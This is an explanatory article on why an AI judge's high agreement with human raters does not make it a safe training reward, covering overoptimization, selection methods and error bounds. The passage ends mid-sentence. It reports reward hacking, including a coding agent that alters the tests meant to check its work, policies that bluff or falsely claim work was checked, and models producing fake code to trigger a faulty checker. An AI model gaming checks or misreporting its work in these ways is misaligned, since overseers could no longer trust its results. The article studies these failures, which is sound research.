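# Why agreement with human raters does not make an AI judge a safe training reward

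## What an agreement rate measures and how a judge becomes a reward

An AI judge is a language model that scores a response to a prompt, or picks the better of two responses. Developers first used such judges to compare chatbots, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. They now also use the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) explains that developers do this because no program can check whether an essay is good in the way it can check whether code passes its tests, and because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person could grade during training.

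Developers usually test a judge against people before relying on it. The standard result is an agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge's choice of winner matches the human label. A high rate is good evidence that the judge can replace people on comparisons like those in the test. Whether the judge would also make a safe reward is a separate question that depends on what the rate averages over and how training changes the responses.

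### Counting matches

To measure a judge's agreement rate, a team collects prompts, generates responses from several models, pairs them up, asks both people and the judge which response in each pair they prefer, and counts the matches. In the best-known early example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, took answers from six models and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human voters.

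Those figures are the source of the common claim that AI judges match people "over 80%" of the time. Leaving out ties does a lot of work in them: the 85% rests on 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement with people was 66%, and agreement between people was 63%. (Random guessing would give 33% on that measure, and 50% without ties.)

Newer judges do not always score higher. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three current models judged 500 pairs of data-science reports and matched users' earlier votes 66.2%, 66.6% and 67.2% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI systems, the judge and six human annotators agreed 86.7% of the time on the narrower question of whether a response showed a particular fault. Because the comparisons differ, the *DSArena* figures are not good evidence that judges have become worse since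 2023.

Some notation makes the dependence plain. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the prompts $x$ and response pairs $(y, y')$ come, $J$ the judge's pick and $H$ the human label. The agreement rate is

$$A(J, D) = \Pr_{(x,\,y,\,y') \sim D}\big[\,J(x,y,y') = H(x,y,y')\,\big].$$

The agreement rate is an average over $D$, so it depends on both the judge and $D$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) includes this dependence in its definition of error, which is the expected disagreement between the learned score and the true one on two responses drawn from the model before any selection.

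With the same judge and the same people, the agreement rate can still vary widely depending on which models are compared. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A team could therefore raise its judge's agreement rate by adding a weak model to the models being compared.

This matters for training, where the responses being compared usually come from one model answering the same prompt several times. Zheng and colleagues built such pairs for a different test by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. When they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They add that even people sometimes could not tell such answers apart. Still, a judge's agreement with human raters on a model's own responses may be well below its published agreement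 rate even before training begins.

### Why 100% is rarely the ceiling

People disagree with one another, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people, at least half, prefers one of two responses. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person with probability $p$. Human–human agreement of 81% could mean an 89% majority on every question, or unanimity on some questions and an even split on the rest. The best possible judge would then score between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% is within that range. So a judge can beat the human–human figure by siding with the majority more often than a single person does, without noticing anything that people miss.

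Researchers often pool several ratings into one label, which hides this disagreement. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined the individual ratings in three software-engineering benchmarks. On every criterion, more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus. In one case, six people rated how well a commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a change in code) described the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. Pooling also makes the judge look better than it is, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. To correct for this, He and colleagues also scored each human rater against the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline on all three benchmarks.

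It also matters which people supplied the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers, although each panel was internally consistent. These are correlations, not agreement rates, but an agreement rate also depends on the raters, so a report of one should specify $H$ as well as $D$. Human raters can also be wrong, and an agreement rate does not show when they are.

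### Three ways to turn verdicts into training

A *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses to each prompt. The *base policy* is that model before training against the judge. A measurement is *offline* if it uses responses collected before training and *on-policy* if it uses the current policy's own responses.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a judge, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, has the judge score them and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N strengthens the selection for high scores.

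Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does change the weights. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

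If four responses score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and it is the same whether or not the 8 was a mistake.

A judge that compares pairs of responses can also supply the scores used as rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) set each response's reward to its win rate against the rest of its group, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the group size. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reduced the number of comparisons by placing 16 responses in a ring and comparing only neighbors, which took 16 calls to the judge instead of 120. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, which cancelled the judge's position bias.

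Online DPO works from pairs directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights so that the preferred response $y^+$ gains probability relative to the rejected response $y^-$, by increasing

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model. Ordinary DPO uses a preference dataset that someone collected before training and never updates. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead sampled two fresh responses from the current policy at each step and asked a language model to choose. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use the same loop, show the judge each pair in both orders, and drop the pair if the two verdicts cancel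 out. The comparisons that the judge must get right therefore change as the policy changes. Raychev and colleagues treat agreement on fixed human-written stories and agreement on the policy's own stories as two different measurements.

### Proxy reward, gold evaluator and KL divergence

In all of these methods, the judge's score is a *proxy reward*, which training maximizes in place of what people want. Experimenters therefore need a separate measure to tell whether the policy is really improving. Asking people at every step costs too much, so most experiments use a *gold evaluator*, a stronger model or an answer key that stands in for human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern. It used a model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimized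 policies against the smaller models. The paper's term *overoptimization* now refers to the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

A gold evaluator also has limits. Raychev and colleagues trained one that agrees with labels derived from Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but they point out that this does not show it would agree with people on what a policy writes after training. An answer key is more reliable, but only some tasks have one.

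Experimenters also need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 3 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 20 times as likely under that policy as under the base policy. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the divergence as a budget, and note that true performance can level off or decline once a policy has spent too much of it. The budgets do not compare across methods, though. Gao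 and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve a policy and to spoil it.

### AI judges and reward models

Much of the early research, including that of Gao and colleagues, used reward models, which are networks trained on preference data to score responses numerically. A reward model scores each response separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, whereas a pairwise AI judge sees two responses side by side. An AI judge also reads instructions, can follow a written rubric, and may reason at length before its verdict. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Liu and colleagues explicitly use "LLM-judge" for both.

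AI judges and reward models both produce an imperfect score that training pushes upward. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the term "reward model" because it describes an optimization target and does not imply an accurate picture of human values. But the errors can differ in kind. A judge that reads instructions can mistake part of a response for an instruction, a weakness with no close counterpart in a network that only outputs a number. Results on reward models are therefore a reason to expect overoptimization with AI judges too, but a poor guide to when it will start or how bad it will get.

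### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on agreement alone is short.

1. An agreement rate is an average over a fixed sample of responses.
2. Training moves the policy toward responses that the judge favors, whether or not the sample contained any like them.
3. Some of the responses that the judge favors are bad.

A kind of bad response can therefore be rare or absent in the validation sample but common in the trained policy's output. This can happen even at 98% agreement, because the judge's few wrong verdicts may be on the responses that selection keeps.

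The claim about averages is true by definition, and the algorithms are designed to move a policy toward what the judge favors. The claim that bad responses can score well needs evidence, which is not hard to find. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy in training wrote a fluent solution to a word problem that required adding 5, 8 and 28. It gave 31 instead of 41, and the stronger of the judges in the experiment accepted it.

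How much damage such errors do depends on their pattern. A policy can learn little from scattered mistakes but more from a consistent leaning. In the *DSArena* comparisons, the judges chose the report with more tool calls (steps in which the model runs code or another program) 67.9% of the time, against 60.6% for people. A policy in training could easily learn to make more tool calls. The gap does not prove the judges wrong, since users may undervalue careful checking, but training amplifies this kind of regularity. This doesn't show that training against a judge must fail. A developer can stop early, as the makers of the Indian-language model did when they took a checkpoint from step 20 to limit drift, but the agreement rate alone doesn't indicate when to stop.

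### Two meanings of "safe"

A "safe" reward can mean one that leaves the trained policy's quality at least as high as the base policy's, as judged by people or against an answer key. Most experiments test this because a gold evaluator can measure it.

A safe reward can also mean one that teaches no harmful habit, which is Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main concern. They describe a coding agent that earns a high reward by altering the tests meant to check its work. If that happens often enough in training, they argue, the model may learn a general tendency to act as if the ends justify the means, and carry it into tasks unrelated to code. A reward can be safe in one sense but not the other. A policy might solve more problems than before, raising its average quality, while also learning to bluff on those it cannot solve.

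## A worked example: a judge with 98% agreement that fails under selection

Suppose one in every 100 responses from the base policy is an *exploit*, meaning a response that people rank below all the others and the judge ranks above them. It could contain a claim that everything was checked when none of the work was done. The judge ranks the remaining 99% exactly as people would.

Take two responses at random. The judge picks the wrong one only if exactly one of them is an exploit, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%. Its agreement rate is therefore about 98.0%, well above GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench. (In one pair in 10,000 both responses are exploits, and people have no preference.)

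### Best-of-N with this judge

Let quality be the percentile at which people would place a response among the ordinary ones, from 0 to 1, with exploits at 0. If a batch of N responses contains no exploit, the judge picks the best of the batch, which has a mean percentile of N/(N+1). If the batch does contain an exploit, the judge picks that, and quality is 0. The chance of a batch without exploits is $0.99^N$, so mean quality is

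$$V(N) = 0.99^N \times \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

| N | Chance of no exploit in the batch | Mean percentile of the winner if there is none | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 52.6% | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 7.6% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Quality rises at first because choosing among even a few responses helps a lot, and a small batch seldom contains an exploit. After that, enlarging the batch adds little quality, while each extra response still has a 1% chance of being an exploit. Quality peaks at N = 9 and is exactly the same at N = 10, because the gain from the tenth response cancels the added risk. From N = 69 on, the judge's selections are worse on average than responses picked at random.

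Selecting with this judge leads to overoptimization, even though the judge almost always agrees with people. The problem is not visible in the judge's own ranking, where the winner's mean percentile is N/(N+1) at every N. At N = 256 that mean is 0.996, but people would put 92% of the winners last.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that covers any judge:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

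Here $u$ is a response's percentile in the judge's ranking, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of responses at that percentile. In the example, $Q(u)$ rises steadily until $u = 0.99$ and then drops to zero, and the integral gives the same result as the formula above. As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates at the top of the ranking. At N = 64, about half of it falls on the top 1%, which barely affects an agreement rate. Gui and colleagues also prove that best-of-N performance can decline only if $Q(u)$ decreases somewhere.

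Selection also changes the agreement rate itself. Suppose exploits make up half of the policy's outputs, roughly what best-of-64 produces. A quarter of random pairs then contain two exploits, which people cannot separate. Another quarter contain two ordinary responses, which the judge orders correctly. The remaining half contain one of each, and the judge gets all of those wrong. It is right on only one in three of the pairs that people can separate. For any share $q$ of exploits, the rate is

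$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)} = \frac{1-q}{1+q},$$

which is 98% at the start and, with the same judge, 4% for the outputs of best-of-256.

### A judge with 75% agreement that keeps working

A much less accurate judge might give a score equal to the true quality plus noise, where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The score's correlation with quality is then $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. For normal variables, the agreement rate is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is exactly 75% here.

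Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much true quality to expect from a high score of this kind. If $X$ is quality, $Z$ the noise and $\hat{X} = X + Z$ the score, and both have mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Because quality and noise have equal variances, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. The highest of 256 scores averages about 4.0 standard deviations of quality above the mean, so best-of-256 improves quality by about 2.0 standard deviations. A perfect judge would improve it by 2.8. On the percentile scale of the table, the noisy judge's winner averages about 0.94, compared with 0.08 for the judge with 98% agreement. The more accurate judge still picks slightly better winners at N = 10, but the noisy judge picks better ones by N = 16, and their average quality never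 falls as N grows.

The noisy judge makes far more mistakes, but they don't consistently favor any one response. A poor response needs an unusually large error in its favor to rank first, and a good response with the same error would score higher still. The judge with 98% agreement makes only one mistake, which is to overrate the same bad response every time.

The direction of the judge's errors also matters. Suppose people rank 1% of responses above all others, and the judge ranks them last. This judge also agrees with people 98.0% of the time, because it too is wrong only on pairs with exactly one such response. Under best-of-256, it picks the best of the remaining responses, at around the 99th percentile of all responses, so the developer loses very little quality.

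Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, made a similar comparison for training with a KL penalty. They calculated the effect of a reward that reverses the order of the best responses, and of one that reverses the order of the worst. Reversing the best made the win rate collapse as KL divergence grew. A reward that ordered the top 10% correctly and misgraded everything else came close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL. False positives near the top of the ranking are therefore the most worrying errors, but an agreement rate counts them the same as any others.

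### When noise stops being harmless

The reassuring result for the 75% judge depends on the noise being independent of quality and rarely extreme. Gui and colleagues work out what happens when quality is bounded and the noise has other distributions. With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than normal noise, quality rises to a plateau. With heavier tails, as in Student's t-distribution, the highest scores come mostly from noise, and quality eventually falls back to the base policy's average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for policies that keep only responses above a rising score threshold.

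Even normally distributed noise can do harm if its spread is larger for some responses than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre responses closer to it. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the score is unbiased. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and strong enough selection brings average quality back to zero. In simulations, Gui and colleagues made the noise largest for the worst responses, and selection could then do worse than a random pick. One of the failing scores had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

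The same thing can happen when responses are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong responses. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong ones catch up at a batch size of roughly $N^\star$, where

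$$\ln N^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{gap between the means}}{\text{gap between the standard deviations}}\right)^{2}.$$

This batch size can differ enormously between judges with the same accuracy. Let $\sigma_c = 1$. A judge with a gap of 2 between the means and $\sigma_w = 1.65$ prefers the correct response in 85% of mixed pairs, and so does a judge with a gap of 1.6 and $\sigma_w = 1.2$. Wrong responses catch up at about N = 110 with the first judge and at about N = 80 trillion with the second.

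Independence is doubtful in practice. Yano and colleagues used real reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong optimization, a decline that independent normal noise cannot produce. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

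The judge with the exploit may not be typical. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers a program can check, using 32 responses per prompt. The responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on one code-generation task. Ordinary rank accuracy and a measure of the top of the ranking were about equally good at predicting where a cap on N would help (0.972 and 0.983, where 0.5 is chance). So reward models that fail at the top often rank poorly overall too, and an offline accuracy score can catch them. But a pool of 32 responses per prompt cannot rule out a decline that begins at a larger N.

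### Scattered and concentrated errors in training

The difference between these errors also matters when training changes the model's weights. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it is equally likely on all responses that are equally correct. They call it systematic if it depends on the question or on something in the response, such as its format or a particular word. These definitions are for verifiers, which mark each response right or wrong, but they fit judges too. Unlike random errors, which are spread across all kinds of responses, systematic errors are concentrated in a kind that a policy may learn to produce.

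A short calculation from Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explains why scattered errors are fairly mild. Let the verifier accept a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and reject a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. A wrong response earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1 - \rho^-$, so being right is worth

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

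With 20% errors in each direction, $J$ is 0.6. Correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, but by a smaller margin, and in most experiments this mainly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But a different model in the same work collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, which the formula does not predict.

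Concentrated errors can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker with deliberately added faults. One fault made the checker accept any response containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. They also found that complete collapse was possible even when the false-positive rate was very low at the start of training, and that in one case a checker with strictly more errors did less harm because of how those errors were arranged.

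### An exploit too rare to show up in validation

A team that tests the judge on 500 pairs looks at 1,000 responses. If the exploit appears in one response in 100, the sample would contain about ten, and a careful reader might notice them. If it appears in only one in 10,000, the chance that the sample contains none is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The team would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of including at least one. A single exploit among the 500 pairs would lower the agreement rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement between raters.

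A best-of-N trial might not reveal the problem either. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top-ranked fraction $\delta$ of responses has little effect until N approaches $1/\delta$. With this exploit, best-of-100 gives a mean quality of 0.98, and only 1% of its outputs are exploits.

Reinforcement learning can be less forgiving. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy. As Zhang and colleagues note, the policy that does best under this objective is

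$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. The constant $\beta$ acts as a temperature, so a given difference in reward counts for more when $\beta$ is lower. Suppose the judge gives all ordinary responses the same score and gives the exploit a score $10\beta$ higher. The exploit's weight is then $0.0001 \times e^{10} \approx 2.20$, while the other responses together weigh about 1.00. The exploit's share of the policy's output is 2.20/3.20, or about 69%.

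The exploit's share of outputs is very sensitive to the size of its advantage. It would be only 1.5% at an advantage of $5\beta$ and 94% at $12\beta$. A developer who halves $\beta$ to get more improvement from the same judge could therefore go from a policy that rarely uses the exploit to one that uses it most of the time.

At $10\beta$ the policy has a KL divergence of about 5.7 nats from the base policy. Best-of-N reaches the same divergence at about N = 820, but only 8% of its outputs would be exploits. This is because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, while the exponential formula makes this exploit almost 7,000 times as likely. Sriraman and Block use this limit on best-of-N in their general bounds. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to rare responses, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) construct their worst case for it from such responses in *Is Best-of-N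 the Best of Them?*.

### Whether training finds the exploit, and how it spreads

The exponential formula describes a fully optimized policy, which real training may never reach. An algorithm such as GRPO learns only from responses that the policy generates. If the base policy never produces the exploit, the judge's vulnerability to it has no effect unless training makes the exploit more likely in some other way.

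But training samples far more responses than validation does. A run with 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt generates about 100,000 responses in 100 steps, so an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about ten times. If the other 15 responses in its group all have the same lower score, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. The update makes the exploit more likely, so it is more likely to appear in later groups. Best-of-N lacks this feedback because every batch comes from the same base policy.

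Policies do not learn to exploit every fault in a judge. Egashira and colleagues relate the damage to how often the policy initially produces the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earns. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger word that the checker accepted only half the time. An exploit that is obvious to people may therefore do no harm if the policy rarely produces it or the judge only sometimes rewards it.

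The invented example also treats the exploit as one isolated response, but a change to a model's weights affects many similar responses. In the arithmetic experiment, the models learned to write Python-like code, which nothing ran, and to put an arbitrary number where its output would go, instead of just adding the word "python" to otherwise normal solutions. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The checker's fault was equally simple in both cases, but these models did arithmetic worse in code than in ordinary written solutions.

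## What can be proved from agreement on a fixed sample

No agreement rate below 100% can guarantee that a judge is safe to optimize against without limit. In the worked example, best-of-N will almost always pick the exploit once N is large enough, however rare the exploit is.

Theory can still offer guarantees for limited optimization, but they are incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind preference training, lists finding the conditions under which optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems. The existing results measure the judge's error in different ways, and what they can guarantee depends largely on the measure used.

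### From agreement to win rate

The measure closest to an agreement rate is the *pairwise win-rate error* of Sriraman and Block. Let $\phi_J(y,y')$ be 1 if the judge prefers $y$, 0 if it prefers $y'$ and ½ if it sees a tie, and let $\phi_H$ be the same for the true preference. The error is

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_0}\big[\,|\phi_J(y,y') - \phi_H(y,y')|\,\big].$$

Both responses in each pair come from the base policy $\pi_0$. If there are no ties, the error $\varepsilon$ is one minus the agreement rate on these pairs, so a judge with 98% agreement has an error of 0.02.

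The goal is a high *win rate*, the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the base policy. Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1) according to the judge's scores. The question is how far below that the true win rate could be.

Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before, because a batch of N is at most N times as likely to contain it as a single draw. It follows that the judge's mistakes are at most N times as frequent when one response in each pair comes from best-of-N:

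$$\big|\text{judge's win rate} - \text{true win rate}\big| \le N\varepsilon.$$

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the bound rules out no possible value once $N\varepsilon$ reaches 1. This happens at N = 5 with 80% agreement and at N = 50 with 98% agreement.

The bound stops being useful well before then. It guarantees a true win rate of at least N/(N+1) − Nε, and the developer needs more than 50%, which is what the base policy scores against itself. At 98% agreement, the guarantee peaks at about 74% when N = 6 and falls below 50% after N = 22. At 80% agreement, it never reaches 50%. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if agreement exceeds about 91.7%, which is higher than GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench.

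The bound is also pessimistic. For the judge with the 1% exploit, the true win rate of best-of-10 is about 0.09 below the judge's estimate, while the bound allows a gap of 0.20.

Reinforcement learning has no built-in cap like N on how much more likely a response can become. For any policy $\pi$ and any $M \ge 1$, Sriraman and Block prove that the gap is at most

$$M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - M\right)_{+}\right].$$

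The second term is the probability that $\pi$ gives to responses in excess of M times their original probability. Suppose training makes every response that the policy still produces about 20 times as likely, which is a KL divergence of 3 nats. At 98% agreement, the judge's win rate could be wrong by up to 0.40. At 4 nats the factor is 55 and the bound is above 1, which is no limit at all because a win rate can't be wrong by more than 1.

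### What tuned best-of-N achieves

Sriraman and Block also compare best-of-N with any other policy $\pi^*$ that a developer might hope to match. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that policy's by at most

$$N\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

As N grows, the first term rises because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response that the judge overrates, and the second term falls because the batch is also more likely to contain a response as good as those of $\pi^*$. A matching lower bound shows that no method that only samples from the base policy and reads the judge's scores can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Best-of-N is therefore essentially optimal for win rate if the developer chooses N well. The right N depends on both $\varepsilon$ and $\pi^*$, and too large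 an N can still lead to reward hacking.

They propose a simple remedy, which is to draw N responses, keep the fraction 1/M with the highest scores and return one of those at random. The shortfall is then at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N},$$

so increasing N no longer does harm. With M = 10 and the 1% exploit, about a tenth of the outputs would be exploits however large N became. Mean quality would settle near 0.86, whereas best-of-1,000 would return the exploit almost every time. The developer still has to choose M, though, and the best choice depends on the same unknowns.

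The results above concern win rate, which ignores how much better one response is than another. For expected reward, Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards are unbounded, any pairwise error above zero, however small, can lead to an arbitrarily large loss. In their proof, the judge gives the same top score to a group of responses whose true values differ, so no method can tell them apart by score. Multiplying the true values by a large constant makes the loss as large as desired without changing any comparison. An agreement rate also ignores how much an error matters, since it counts a wrong verdict about a dull joke the same as one about a lethal dose.

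### Coverage

To say anything about expected reward, a theorem needs to know the size of the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the judge's score and the true reward on the base policy's responses, written $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$. They combine it with a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

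which measures how much more often a good policy $\pi^*$ gives its typical responses than the base policy does. If one in 100 of the base policy's responses is good, and $\pi^*$ gives only those responses in the same proportions, the coefficient is 100. A large coefficient means poor coverage.

Their lower bound applies to every method that uses the judge's scores, from best-of-N to something far more elaborate. For any coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a judge with the stated squared error, a true reward and a policy $\pi^*$ with coefficient at most $C$ such that the method's expected reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at least

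$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the judge's typical error is 0.1, its squared error is 0.01. With a coefficient of 100, the guaranteed shortfall is then 0.25. It is this large because rare good responses barely affect an average over the base policy's responses. If 1% of the responses are good, a judge could be wrong by a full point on all of them, exactly right on the rest, and still have a squared error of only 0.01.

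The result describes the worst judge with a given error, and a typical judge with that error may do much better. It still shows that we can get a better guarantee either by improving the judge's average accuracy or by starting from a base policy that already produces good responses fairly often.

Huang and colleagues are less favorable to best-of-N than Sriraman and Block. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N in expected reward shrinks only as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^{2/3}$, whereas the lower bound shrinks as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$. At a typical error of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The two results are compatible because Sriraman and Block's result concerns win rate rather than expected reward.

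The proposed alternative to best-of-N is a "pessimistic" form of sampling. It rejects responses that score below a threshold and accepts the others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. An accepted response's weight therefore grows linearly with its score, instead of exponentially as under a KL penalty, so one overrated response has less influence. This method matches the lower bound up to a constant, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

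But the optimal guarantee holds only if the developer sets the threshold using the coverage coefficient and the squared error, and the developer probably knows neither. Sriraman and Block also point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments, with either higher quality or fewer samples.

### Correlation instead of agreement

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the correlation $r$ between proxy reward and true reward on the base policy's behavior. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

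Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. The theorem guarantees that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the base policy. This is another measure of how far the policy has moved, and it equals the trained policy's own coverage coefficient minus one.

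With a correlation of 0.9 between judge and truth and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.436)/0.9 = +0.63 if the chi-squared divergence is 1. If the divergence is 10, the bound is (1 − 1.378)/0.9 = −0.42, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The two cases differ only in how far the policy moved to get the same proxy gain.

A negative bound might only mean that the theorem is weak. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, checked this by solving for the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. With the same numbers, their bound is +0.90 at a divergence of 1 and −0.41 at a divergence of 10. So the first guarantee was too cautious, but the possible loss is real. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, when

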